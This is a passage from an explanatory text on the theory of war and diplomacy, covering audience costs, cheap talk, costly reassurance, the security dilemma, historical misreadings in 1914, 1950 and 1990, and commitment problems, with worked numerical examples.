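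The historian Marc Trachtenberg made a similar case against the theory in 2012. *Chapter 5 Audience costs (Week 7)*, a set of reading notes on his article, quotes him on the 1911 crisis between Germany and France over Morocco. The Mansion House speech by David Lloyd George, a senior British minister, had a major effect on how that crisis ended. Trachtenberg argues that British leaders wanted Germany to understand that they were willing to fight if it asked for too much, and were not trying to make it politically impossible to back down. He also argues that opponents ignored leaders' public commitments and that other factors better explain how crises end.

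Slantchev replies that some of the historical criticism targets a claim that is not part of audience cost theory, because the theory does not specify which kinds of regime can generate these costs. Jessica Weeks, for example, argues that most kinds of autocracy can generate them too. Slantchev also argues that leaders who take care to avoid audience costs must believe the costs are real.

The two positions are compatible. A leader who fears audience costs has good reason to keep threats vague, and voters have little to punish if the leader backs down from a vague threat. Audience costs may therefore influence what leaders say without often making their threats believable. The island example probably overstates how much a rival can learn from a typical public threat.

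### When private words carry information

Governments say a great deal to each other in private, where voters cannot hold them to it. Much of this is *cheap talk*, statements a government can make without sacrificing or committing to anything. Schelling wrote that an adversary's words are not inherently credible, and Fearon doubted that cheap talk mattered much in international disputes.

Even when a message is free to send, the sender may have a reason not to lie, because the recipient's reaction can hurt the sender. Trager uses money to illustrate how this differs from a costly signal. If sending a message costs $100, the message is a costly signal. If sending it is free but leads the recipient to take $100 from the sender, game theorists still count it as costless, because the loss comes from the recipient's reaction.

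**Partly shared interests.** An employer can't just trust a job applicant who claims to have experience. Trager points out that the claim is more believable if the job is flying a plane, because an applicant who lied might crash. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can be more precise the more closely the two sides' interests match. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, cheap talk conveys nothing.

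The standard version of their model can describe two allies. One is on an exposed frontier and knows how serious a threat it faces, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The other wants to send an amount of help that matches the threat. The exposed ally always wants 0.1 more than that, so its partner cannot simply believe an exact figure it reports.

The exposed ally can still credibly say whether the threat is above or below 0.3. Its partner then sends the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "below" and 0.65 for "above". When the threat is exactly 0.3, the exposed ally wants 0.4, which is equally far from both amounts. It prefers 0.15 when the threat is lower and 0.65 when the threat is higher, so it has no reason to lie. If it wanted only 0.02 more help than its partner thought right, it could credibly distinguish five levels of threat. If it wanted 0.25 more,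 it could not credibly convey anything about the threat.

Adversaries share some interests. Two captains on a collision course can believe each other about which way they mean to turn, even if their governments are enemies, because both want to avoid a collision. The governments will find it harder to believe each other about how much they would concede to avoid a war.

**A reputation for honesty.** Anne Sartori argued that states hesitate to bluff because a state caught bluffing will find it harder to convince others later. Suppose an irresolute defender values the island at 0.3 and can keep it by bluffing, but the challenger has a one-in-four chance of calling the bluff. If the defender would then lose a reputation worth 1.5 in future disputes, bluffing is worth 0.75 × 0.3 − 0.25 × 1.5 = −0.15 on average, so conceding is better. A resolute defender doesn't risk being caught bluffing, because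 it will fight if challenged.

This gives states a reason to concede openly on minor issues, so that others will believe them on important ones. It works less well for a government that expects few further disputes or is desperate to win the present one. Scholars disagree about how much reputation matters. Trager thinks the historical record shows that it has been important, but he doubts that it explains many of the cases in which governments believed private messages.

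Shuhei Kurizaki argued that a private threat can succeed where a public one would fail, because the threatened state can yield without being publicly humiliated. Suppose a state values going to war at 0.40 and yielding at 0.45. If the threat is private, the state will yield. If the threat is public and yielding would humiliate the leader, lowering the value of yielding by 0.10 to 0.35, the state will fight.

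According to Trager's summary of Kurizaki's argument, a private threat does not make the target think the threatening state is more likely to follow through, but the target does not dismiss it either. Private threats can therefore help prevent a war without revealing anyone's resolve. Leaders may also prefer privacy for political reasons. In *Going Private*, Baum (2004) argues that American presidents often keep a crisis out of public view when the strategic stakes are modest, even though a public stand might make them more credible abroad.

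**Threats that could sour relations.** In the autumn of 1876 Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied, as delicately as it could, that it could not guarantee its neutrality and that a lasting weakening of Austria would be against its interests. Russian leaders believed the message, even though it was private and too vague to stake Germany's reputation on. The Tsar was openly upset for days, and a Russian diplomat later wrote that Russia gave up on declaring war on Austria because of Bismarck's warning.

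Trager argues that the Russians believed the message because Germany had something to lose by sending it. A state that thinks another is hostile may look for new allies, build arms or even strike first. If Germany had not cared much about Austria, it would have had little reason to risk its good relations with Russia.

In the island example, suppose a private warning would lead the challenger to rearm and find new allies, leaving the defender 0.4 worse off. A resolute defender would still gain by giving the warning and an irresolute one would not, just as with the mobilisation. Here, though, the loss comes from the challenger's reaction. The mechanism should therefore be weaker between open enemies, who have less goodwill to lose and may already be preparing for war. In *Long Term Consequences of Aggressive Diplomacy*, Trager warns that policymakers should pay more attention to these reactions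 than standard theories suggest, because the reactions can outlast the dispute that provoked them.

These reactions can also give a resolute state a reason to keep quiet. Suppose it expects its rival to be resolute too, and believes that the rival underestimates it. A warning would probably lead the rival to prepare for war, so the state says nothing in the hope of catching it unprepared. Trager shows that war can follow even when the state could have sent a believable warning that would have made the rival give way. In 1716, the French diplomat François de Callières similarly advised threatening another ruler only just before attacking, so that the ruler would have no time to find allies.

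In Trager's simulations, being able to communicate in this way made conflict less likely overall. Trager also examined documents by British foreign policy elites from the 60 years between the Crimean War and the First World War. He reports that about half of the inferences they drew came from diplomatic encounters, so officials gave some weight to what diplomats told them. The figure does not show how often those inferences were correct, and it comes from only one country.

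### How a peaceful state proves that it is peaceful

Mobilising to show resolve can worsen the security dilemma by frightening a peaceful neighbour. A state that wants to reassure its neighbour has to do something an aggressive state would not. The political scientist Andrew Kydd calls this *costly reassurance*.

Talk is a poor way to reassure a neighbour, because an aggressive state gains even more than a peaceful one if the neighbour lowers its guard. Kydd argues that a peaceful state should instead make itself somewhat more vulnerable, in a way that would set back an aggressor much more. For example, withdrawing tanks from a border takes away some of a peaceful state's protection, but it would take away an aggressive state's means of attack.

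| State withdrawing its tanks | Gain if the neighbour relaxes | Cost of withdrawing | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Aggressive | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 |

With these illustrative numbers, only a peaceful state withdraws its tanks, so the neighbour can safely relax. A withdrawal half as large, with half the sacrifice, would not be convincing. An aggressive state would gain 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 from it, so the neighbour would be right to treat it as a possible trick.

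A peaceful state may also be too frightened to withdraw its tanks. If it thinks its neighbour might attack, a weaker border is more dangerous, and the loss from withdrawing might rise from 0.1 to 0.35. That is more than the 0.3 it would gain, so it keeps its tanks where they are. Two peaceful states that distrust each other enough can stay armed on the border indefinitely, because each sees the other's tanks as a reason to keep its own there.

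Kydd used this account to help explain the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw several tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A Soviet government that planned to attack Western Europe would have needed those divisions. Earlier Soviet statements about peaceful intentions had not required giving up any forces.

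But a withdrawal that reassures a peaceful neighbour may tempt an opportunistic one to attack. A state that cannot tell which kind it faces might do better to build fixed defences, which show that it is willing to pay to hold its border but are of little use for an invasion.

### What a private line can carry

A private message over a hotline or through an ambassador is cheap talk. Leaving aside what leaders learn from meeting face to face, a government needs some reason to think the sender would not want to lie before it believes such a message.

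Rival governments often share an interest in the truth about an accident. If a missile goes off course, the government that fired it usually wants its rival to know that it was not an attack, and the rival wants to avoid retaliating by mistake. Even so, a government that might use a false accident report to cover a real attack will have trouble convincing anyone. Governments bargaining over territory have less of this shared interest.

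A private line can also make an act that requires sacrifice easier to interpret. Tanks moving away from a border might be going home or to another front. A message can say where they are going and when they should arrive, so the other side knows what to check for with satellites. The withdrawal itself is still more convincing than the message, but if the message proves accurate, the sender's next one may be easier to believe.

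Threats and assurances are probably more believable when they come through an embassy than over a hotline. An embassy's diplomats make many small statements that the host government can later check, so they have more chances to build a reputation for honesty and more to lose by lying. Leaders who use a hotline only in emergencies have few such chances on the line, so how much the other side believes them will depend mostly on their governments' other dealings.

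## How sincere messages are misread, and three wars blamed on it

Even an honest message can be misread. In 1973 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev told President Nixon that the status quo in the Middle East was unacceptable, and his foreign minister later said that war could break out there at any time. The two countries had promised to consult each other about threats to peace, and *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) suggests that the Soviets may well have thought they were keeping that promise. The Americans took the statements as threats. When Egypt and Syria attacked Israel that autumn, the Americans felt that Moscow had failed to warn them.

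### The spiral model and the deterrence model

The political scientist Robert Jervis contrasted two mistakes that a government can make about an adversary. In the *deterrence model*, which he also calls the World War II model, the government fails to recognise an aggressor and offers concessions, which the aggressor takes as a sign that nobody will fight. In the *spiral model*, or World War I model, the government mistakes a frightened neighbour for an aggressor and relies on threats. The neighbour then arms itself, which seems to confirm the original suspicion.

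A course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare extends the deterrence model. An aggressor that has won concessions by making threats will make more. If its victim later decides to stand firm, the earlier concessions may lead the aggressor to doubt the victim's resolve and push far enough to start a war.

The same action can be right under one model and wrong under the other. Suppose a neighbour is arming, and a government can respond by reinforcing its border, pulling its troops back, or building fixed defences while offering talks. The table gives made-up chances of war for each choice.

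| Response | Chance of war if the neighbour is frightened | Chance of war if the neighbour is an aggressor |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforce the border | 30% | 10% |
| Pull back | 5% | 50% |
| Build fixed defences and offer talks | 12% | 18% |

If the government has only the first two choices, reinforcing is safer when the chance that the neighbour is an aggressor exceeds about 38%. Two ministers could agree on every figure in the table and still give opposite advice if one puts that chance at 20% and the other at 60%. Jervis argues that in real debates, too, supporters of the two models disagree mostly about what a particular state wants, and much less about how states behave in general.

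The third choice is never the best against a neighbour whose aims are known, but it is the safest when the chance of facing an aggressor is between about 18% and 69%. Jervis recommends policies like this, which combine firmness with reassurance so that a wrong guess does not lead to disaster, though he says neither governments nor academics have fully worked out how to design them.

Rising hostility between two states does not prove that the spiral model applies. The United States and Japan took increasingly harsh measures against each other before Pearl Harbor, but Jervis argues that these mostly revealed an existing conflict. Japan would rather risk defeat than give up dominating China, and the United States would rather fight than let Japan succeed. Historians disagree in the same way about the Seven Years' War. Patrice Higonnet thought that Britain and France blundered into it over something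 insignificant, while Geoffrey Blainey replied that they were fighting for mastery of North America from the start.

In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera complains that Jervis never spelled out what a spiral consists of, and that this hurt later research. Van Evera defines a spiral as any conflict that feeds on itself, and distinguishes three types with different causes and solutions. One type comes from the security dilemma.

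### The security dilemma, step by step

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) begins with Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag if everyone stays at his post. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the others get nothing. All prefer a share of the stag, but a hunter who suspects someone else will leave has good reason to leave first.

Two states that want only to be safe can be in a similar position. Suppose each gets 1.0 if neither arms and 0.5 if both arm. If only one arms, it gets 0.8 and the other gets 0. Both like mutual restraint best. But if q is the chance that the other side holds back, restraint is worth q on average, and arming is worth 0.8q + 0.5(1 − q). Restraint is better only if q is above about 0.71.

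A state that is 75% sure that its neighbour is peaceful will therefore not arm. If a border incident lowers its confidence to 65%, it will arm, although it still thinks the neighbour is probably peaceful. The neighbour sees the new weapons, becomes less confident, and arms too. Neither state has lied or wanted an advantage over the other.

Arming for defence frightens others because most weapons can also be used to attack. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy that could protect its shipping. Sir Edward Grey, the Foreign Secretary, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any closer to Berlin. Jervis thinks Grey was only half right. Germany's fleet was aimed at Britain, but the British often overlooked that their own navy could seize German colonies and cut off German trade.

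Governments make the problem worse when they assume that everyone understands their motives. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the US Secretary of State, told a Senate committee that the NATO treaty was aimed only at armed aggression. He agreed with Senator Tom Connally that a country with no aggressive plans had no reason to fear it, and quoted the Bible: "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." By this reasoning, any Soviet complaint was evidence of guilt, even though a frightened Soviet Union would have complained just as an aggressive one would.

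Officials can also overlook the option of mutual restraint. A British army memorandum of 1903 recommended building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It covered what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, but it didn't mention the possibility that neither would.

Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) describes the security dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model. A state's build-up can weaken a neighbour's defences, and it can also persuade the neighbour that the state wants to expand for reasons other than its own safety.

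The dilemma is milder for states that can survive a mistake. In the example, suppose a state caught unarmed gets 0.3 instead of 0, perhaps because mountains protect it. It can then hold back as long as q is above 0.5. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait behind the Channel until an aggressor had shown what it wanted. Austria had strong neighbours on several sides and feared that revolutions abroad would spread to it, so it claimed a right to supervise the politics of smaller states, such as those in Italy. Inspections help by giving early warning of cheating. States can also split a large bargain into small steps, so that neither loses much if the other cheats on one.

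A government can also be too alert to the dilemma. In the 1930s many British leaders thought needless hostility had helped cause the First World War, so they were inclined to see Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. Jervis thinks their policy would have suited a Germany that wanted only security, but that with Hitler in power it "helped destroy Europe."

### What leaders and intelligence services notice

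Jervis believes governments overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, partly because threatening acts are more dramatic than restraint. For example, American officials drew few conclusions from the Soviet Union's willingness to sign the Austrian State Treaty of 1955, which ended the occupation of Austria, or from its withdrawal of troops from Finland after the Second World War.

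Yarhi-Milo examined more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to find out which evidence governments use to judge an adversary's long-term intentions. Her cases were British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American views of the Soviet Union under Presidents Carter and Reagan. She found that leaders and intelligence services paid attention to different things, and that leaders often disagreed about what the same costly act meant. She calls this *selective attention*. The theory of costly signals predicts instead that observers would have concentrated on those signals.

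Leaders relied heavily on vivid personal experience. They noted an opponent's tone of voice, mannerisms and mood in private meetings, and they often believed assurances that required no risk or sacrifice from the opponent. They also saw what they expected to see. Sir Robert Vansittart, the top official at the British Foreign Office, distrusted Germany from the start and was among the first to conclude that Hitler meant to expand. Nevile Henderson, the ambassador in Berlin, started with a more favorable view and discounted much of the same evidence.

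Intelligence services mostly judged intentions by counting weapons, which they knew how to do. In April 1938 the British Chiefs of Staff estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, and they treated German readiness as a guide to when Germany might fight, but the Second World War began in September 1939. In the 1980s American intelligence analysts judged Soviet aims by the country's missiles and economic strength. These estimates were partly circular, because analysts predicted Soviet forces from assumptions about Soviet intentions and then treated the predictions as evidence of those intentions.

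By mid-1988 Reagan and his Secretary of State, George Shultz, had fundamentally changed their view of Soviet aims, largely because of their meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev. The available intelligence estimates did not change until mid-1989, after Gorbachev had announced the troop cuts that count as convincing reassurance in Kydd's theory. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's first defence secretary, never changed his mind while in office.

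A government that wants to reassure a rival may therefore need to reach several audiences in different ways. For example, it might need warm conversations to reassure a president and tank withdrawals to reassure the president's analysts. But the evidence comes only from Western democracies watching dictatorships. Yarhi-Milo also did not try to establish whether anyone read the dictatorships' intentions correctly, since that would require knowing what the Soviet and Nazi leaders believed about their own plans.

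### Whether leaders can read each other in person

Holmes (2013), in *The Force of Face-to-Face Diplomacy*, argues that people can learn more from each other in person than many scholars assume. Those scholars dismiss meetings between leaders as uninformative because leaders have reasons to lie. Holmes draws on *mirror neurons*, brain cells that are active both when an individual does something and when it watches another do the same thing. He thinks such mechanisms give people some direct access to each other's intentions.

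*Mirror Neurons and Social Cognition* concludes that mirror neurons play a "fairly minimal role" in how people understand one another, which would undermine Holmes's mechanism. Leaders might still learn from a meeting in other ways, for instance by asking an unexpected question and watching the other person struggle to answer.

British prime minister Neville Chamberlain's meetings with Hitler in September 1938 are a counterexample. After the first, Chamberlain wrote to his sister that he had seen hardness and ruthlessness in Hitler's face but still judged him "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word." He told his cabinet that he had gained some personal influence over Hitler and that Hitler would not go back on a promise to him. Some ministers thought Hitler's record of broken promises was better evidence. At Munich, Britain and France agreed that Germany could take the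 Sudetenland, Czechoslovakia's mainly German-speaking border region. German troops marched into Prague in March 1939.

In *Face-to-Face Diplomacy*, Holmes (2018) separates Chamberlain's private intuitions about Hitler from his public declarations. This is reasonable, since a prime minister who has just signed an agreement has political reasons to vouch for the other signatory. But Chamberlain expressed trust in Hitler even in a private letter to his sister. He seems to have noticed the warning signs but misread them.

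Reagan's impression of Gorbachev fits later events much better than the intelligence estimates do. These two cases show that meetings can mislead or help, but not how often each happens. Even an accurate reading of a leader may become outdated, because leaders change their minds or are replaced.

### July 1914

Grey warned Germany late in the crisis, partly because Britain had not decided what it would do. The cabinet was divided, and most ministers were unwilling to promise France that Britain would fight. They agreed on war only after Germany demanded passage through Belgium on 2 August. Before then, Grey could tell the German ambassador what he thought was likely, but he could not truthfully say what Britain intended.

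The ambassador, Prince Lichnowsky, had good access to Grey, but this did not prevent confusion. On 1 August he reported that Britain might stay neutral, and keep France neutral, if Germany attacked only Russia. The Kaiser was delighted and wanted to send his whole army east. His chief of staff protested that it was too late to change the plan, and King George V then telegraphed that there must have been a misunderstanding.

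Russia had warned Germany earlier, and then made military preparations, ordering general mobilisation on 30 July. Russian leaders could have kept their army waiting at the border for weeks, and their foreign minister told the Germans that mobilisation did not mean war. But Germany's war plan depended on defeating France before Russia was ready, so German generals saw each day of Russian mobilisation as a day lost. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August.

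German leaders had expected Britain to remain neutral, and some hoped France and even Russia would stay out. But Jervis suspects these mistakes were "not crucial". He thinks Germany would probably have gone to war even if it had known it would face all three countries, because its leaders believed time was against them and they had to choose between world power and decline.

Others blame Grey more. David Lloyd George, who sat in cabinet with him, later wrote that an earlier warning might have stopped Germany. There is some support for this, because after Grey did speak plainly, the German chancellor urged Austria in the early hours of 30 July to accept mediation. By then Austria had declared war on Serbia, and the chancellor soon gave up the effort.

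Historians' answers depend on what they think Germany wanted. If Fritz Fischer was right that it sought war, clearer signals could at most have changed when the war began. Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), divides responsibility among several governments, which leaves more room for misunderstanding as a cause. An earlier British warning might have led to a pause and more negotiation, but it probably would not have prevented the war. Jervis thinks the war might have been prevented if the emperors had known that it would last four years and what it would bring, because they would have preferred to make concessions. No foreign ambassador could have told them this, because nobody knew it.

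### Korea, 1950

In the autumn of 1950, American-led forces had driven the North Korean army out of South Korea and were approaching the 38th parallel, the old border between North and South. China wanted to keep American troops away from its frontier. Shortly after midnight on 3 October, its premier, Zhou Enlai, summoned the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar, and told him that China would intervene if American troops crossed the parallel, but not if only South Korean troops did.

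Zhou used an Indian diplomat, Panikkar, because Washington did not recognise the Communist government and had no embassy in Beijing. The message still reached Washington in time, before American troops crossed the 38th parallel in force, but American officials did not believe it. They considered Panikkar sympathetic to Beijing and suspected that China was bluffing to influence a coming United Nations vote on Korea.

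The United States also sent a message it believed to be true. Acheson said there was no danger of Chinese intervention, because the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. But in June President Truman had ordered the US Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait, where it protected Mao's defeated rivals on Taiwan from invasion. After that, Chinese leaders had little reason to believe American assurances. Chinese troops began crossing into Korea in large numbers on 19 October.

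American leaders were sure that China had no reason for alarm, so they attributed its intervention to unremitting hostility to the United States rather than to fear. Jervis uses the case to show how a misreading can persist even after an event that should correct it.

Scholars disagree about whether believing Zhou would have kept China out. Allen Whiting argued in *China Crosses the Yalu* that China acted mainly out of concern for its security and that its warnings were serious. Chen Jian, using Chinese sources that became available decades later, argued that Mao also had revolutionary aims and had leaned towards intervention well before the Americans reached the parallel. Thomas Christensen concluded from Mao's telegrams that the last chance for peace ended when American troops crossed the parallel. On that view, later promises to stop short of the Chinese border would have come too late.

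China's leaders had not made a final decision about intervening when Zhou spoke to Panikkar. They decided to intervene a few days later, then reconsidered when Soviet air support looked doubtful. A halt at the parallel might therefore have strengthened those who wanted to stay out.

Of the three wars, clarity had the best chance of helping in this one, though it could have prevented only the war's expansion. An American ambassador in Beijing could have heard the warning directly, which would have removed the doubts about Panikkar, and could have asked what Zhou would accept. But he could not have removed the American belief that China would not dare to fight, or the suspicion that it was bluffing.

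American analysts recognised a related problem in 1953, when they considered how to force an armistice in Korea. They thought the Communist side would probably agree if it faced a clear choice between making concessions and suffering a much larger attack. But they expected it would be very hard to make that choice clear before the attack began. Once the attack began, Communist prestige would be at stake and concessions would be harder.

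### Kuwait, 1990

In July 1990 Saddam Hussein moved Iraqi troops towards Kuwait, which he accused of stealing oil and driving down its price. The Bush administration wanted a peaceful settlement and reasonable relations with Iraq. It had no treaty obligation to defend Kuwait and had not decided whether to fight for it. On 25 July Saddam summoned the American ambassador, April Glaspie, at short notice, so she had no fresh instructions.

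According to a transcript that Iraq later released, Glaspie said that the United States had "no opinion" on Arab disputes such as the one over the Kuwaiti border. Critics took this as permission to invade. Glaspie told the Senate in 1991 that the Iraqis had removed her warnings from the transcript. Her own report of the meeting, which became public much later, records that she asked about the troops and insisted on a peaceful settlement. The two accounts are compatible, because she could decline to say where the border should run and still oppose moving it by force.

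Saddam also told Glaspie that Egypt's president had arranged talks with Kuwait and that nothing would happen before they took place. Misled by this, she reported that tension might be easing. Iraq invaded on 2 August, after the talks had failed.

John Mearsheimer and Stephen Walt argued in 2003 that the United States had in effect given Saddam a green light, even if it did not intend to. Tariq Aziz, Iraq's foreign minister at the time, denied this and described the meeting as routine, though he had reason to deny that an American diplomat had fooled his government. But Hal Brands and David Palkki, who studied captured Iraqi records, found that Saddam had long believed the United States was conspiring against him. Someone who believed that seems unlikely to have relied on a friendly remark from the American ambassador.

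Different words from Glaspie alone would therefore probably not have prevented the invasion. An explicit threat from President Bush, backed by nearby forces, might have. But Bush could not have made that threat sincerely, because his government decided how to respond only after the invasion. The British government in July 1914 and the Chinese government in early October 1950 were also still undecided when a clear statement would have been most useful. When a government has not decided whether to fight, an embassy or hotline can at most convey a warning that it might, and a rival that hopes it will not can easily discount that warning.

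### The selection problem

People remember Zhou's warning and Glaspie's meeting because wars followed. Such cases can show how a message failed, but not how often messages fail without doing harm.

Suppose there are 100 crises, and one government seriously misreads another in 60 of them. War follows in 12 of those 60, and in 8 of the 40 crises where both sides read each other correctly. The risk of war is 20% either way, so misreading makes no difference. But a historian who studied only the 20 wars would find a serious misreading in 12 of them, and could write a persuasive account of how each one led to war. The historian would also need to look at the 80 crises that ended peacefully to discover that misreading had no effect.

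Some misreadings did not lead to war. Britain and Russia did not fight in the Eastern crisis of the late 1870s, although Disraeli's government greatly exaggerated Russia's ambitions, according to the historian Robert Seton-Watson. He thought the Tsar's private telegrams would have reassured even the most suspicious minister. American intelligence overstated Soviet hostility in the last years of the Cold War, which also ended peacefully.

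Such cases are hard to count because historians often cannot tell whether a government misread its rival. Leaders hide their views, and some may not have had clear ones. A reasonable estimate can also turn out wrong. If an official says a rival is 90% likely to back down and the rival fights, the estimate may still have been correct.

Jervis adds that scholars prefer to study conflicts, so they know little about how accurately friendly governments understand each other. He suspects that good relations depend more on routine and on limits to what each side can do than on accurate perceptions.

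## Wars that clear communication does not prevent

Two governments can understand each other completely and still go to war if both see that one of them will later have good reason to break any deal they make now. Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*, and it is the other half of Fearon's explanation of war. In his version, neither side has secrets or changes its aims, so an ambassador has no misunderstanding to clear up.

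### A promise that will not survive a change in power

Suppose two states are dividing a prize that is worth 1 this year and 1 next year. One of them is in decline. It would win a war this year with probability 0.9, but next year with probability only 0.2. Each side loses 0.1 if they fight, and the winner keeps the prize from then on.

If the declining state attacks now, it expects 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.7. The rising state expects 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so it would rather make concessions than fight. The most it can concede this year is the whole prize, worth 1.0. Next year it will expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from fighting, so it will concede at most 0.3. The declining state attacks because peace is worth at most 1.3 to it, less than the 1.7 it expects from war.

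Some deals would leave both states better off than war. The declining state needs an average of at least 0.85 a year to match what it expects from war. If it got 0.90 in both years, it would have 1.8 in total and the rising state 0.2, which is 0.1 more than war for each. But both governments can already see that next year the rising state would get only 0.1 from keeping the deal and 0.7 from fighting, while the declining state would expect only 0.1 from war and would have to accept whatever it could get.

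The rising state's leaders may intend to keep the deal, and the declining state may believe them. This does not make the deal secure, because the rising state will benefit from breaking it later, and someone else may be in office by then. In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. President Obama meant to keep that agreement, but President Trump withdrew the United States from it in 2018.

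Small shifts in power do not cause this problem. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 0.6, the rising state would concede up to 0.7 next year, and peace could just match the 1.7 from war. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues more generally that the side that is weaker now has to promise the stronger side at least as much as the stronger side could secure by using its power now. If the shift in power is large and fast enough, the side that is weaker now will certainly want to break that promise later.

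Fearon's own model has no final year. The states value each period at a fraction δ of the one before, and the rising state's chance of winning jumps once, from p1 to p2. If war costs the declining state c, it attacks when

δp2 − p1 > c(1 − δ)².

Suppose δ is 0.9 and the damage a war does to the declining state equals the value of the whole prize for one period. The right-hand side is then only 0.01, and a rise in the rising state's chance of winning from 50% to 57% is enough to cause a war. The threshold is this low partly because the winner in the model keeps its gains forever, which seldom happens in real wars, and partly because the rising state sets the terms in every period.

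Fearon points out that a declining state in this model fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not fear an attack. He interprets the American war over Kuwait this way. Iraq was not going to invade the United States, but if it had controlled much of the Gulf's oil, it could have charged more for it, whatever Saddam Hussein's intentions were.

The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious about 1914, concluding that fear of decline made German leaders readier to risk war but probably did not cause the war by itself. German leaders feared Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans in return for peace, but nobody would have believed that it would keep the promise once it was stronger, so there was little point in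 offering it. But German leaders also seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way over Serbia.

### First strikes and strategic territory

Fearon compares states that would gain a great deal by attacking first to two gunslingers. Each would rather leave the other alone than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff to enforce promises, neither can rely on the other's promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings do not help, because the one who is killed cannot retaliate.

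Suppose two equally strong states are dividing a prize. Each wins a war 65% of the time if it strikes first and 35% if the other does, and each loses the equivalent of 10% of the prize by fighting. Each then needs at least 55% of the prize to prefer peace to a surprise attack. Those shares add up to 110%, so no division is stable, although both states would do better with an even split than with a war in which neither had the advantage of surprise. If striking first raised the odds of winning only to 55%, each would need 45%, and any split that gave both at least that much would be stable.

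In general, states cannot keep the peace when the gap between a state's odds of winning as attacker and as defender exceeds both sides' combined losses from fighting. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), following Powell, explain that this is the same problem as a sudden shift in power, because a state that waits gives its rival the advantage.

Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars on their own. European leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of attacking first, but they had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks such advantages mostly make other problems worse by shrinking the bargaining range, the set of settlements both sides prefer to war. They create a commitment problem only if attacking first improves the odds of victory. If it only meant smaller losses than defending, the range would narrow but no commitment problem would arise.

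The gunslingers' problem differs from the stag hunt, in which each hunter wants to stay at his post as long as the others do. Fearon thinks two governments in a stag hunt could easily solve the problem by talking, but talking would not make it safe for the gunslingers to turn their backs.

A commitment problem can also arise when the disputed thing is a source of power. Suppose two equal states each expect 0.40 from a war, and one of them holds only 0.35 of the territory. A concession of 0.05 should satisfy it. But if the land it wants is a mountain pass that would raise its chance of winning from 50% to 70%, it could demand between 0.60 and 0.80 once it held the pass. The other state would then be left with between 0.20 and 0.40, so it has little reason to give up the pass when it can expect 0.40 by fighting now.

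In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad in a European war. Finland refused, largely because it did not trust him to stop there after he had just forced the Baltic states to accept Soviet bases. The Soviet Union attacked, starting a war that both countries would rather have avoided. Fearon adds that private information also hampered the bargaining, and that strategic land creates this problem of trust only when states cannot trade it in small pieces. If land could change hands a few metres at a time, with each transfer barely affecting either side's odds of winning a war, the two sides could keep adjusting the terms.

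### Experiments on commitment

Historians can rarely separate the effects of commitment problems and private information, because most real crises contain both. In *Rationalist Experiments on War*, Quek (2015) used laboratory experiments designed to isolate the effect of each on the risk of conflict. The commitment problem sharply increased the incidence of conflict. Private information made no significant difference when power was shifting.

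This experiment is useful support for the theory because the experimenter controls what the participants know and can promise. It does not show that private information is harmless, because the result concerns bargaining while power shifts, and a difference too small to detect in a laboratory could still matter among states. The participants also had much less to lose than a government does.

Quek compared his results with Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941. Japan's leaders expected their position to get worse because an American embargo was draining their oil reserves while the United States built a much larger navy. The case fits his results, but he chose it for its relevance, so it cannot show how common such wars are.

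Powell also emphasises commitment because, he argues, explanations based on private information often account poorly for long wars. But if one side fights because it cannot trust its rival's promises, it is unclear why it would stop before destroying the rival. In 2007, Leventoğlu and Slantchev considered this a gap in the commitment explanation.

### When the shift in power is secret

States often know roughly how fast a rival's economy is growing, but a weapons programme is easier to hide. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at Glance, discusses work by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who argue that shifts in power large and fast enough to create a risk of war usually come from military programmes. If everyone could see such a programme, the threat of attack would normally deter a state from starting it, so the danger comes from programmes that a rival suspects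 but cannot see.

In the two-year example, suppose power will shift only if the weaker state is secretly building a new weapon. The stronger state now gets 0.90 of the prize and the weaker state 0.10. If the weaker state is not building the weapon, the stronger state can keep 0.90 in both years, for a total of 1.8. If it is, the stronger state gets 0.90 this year and at most 0.30 next year, for a total of at most 1.2. War now is worth 1.7 to the stronger state, so it attacks if it thinks the chance of a secret weapon is above about 17%. If that chance is 20%, it attacks, and four times out of five the weaker state was not building the weapon.

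The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 largely over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. Wars like this occur only when there is both a commitment problem, because the weaker state cannot credibly promise never to exploit a new weapon, and private information, because it cannot prove that it has no such weapon. If it could do either, the stronger state would not need to fear a shift in power.

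### Ukraine, 2022

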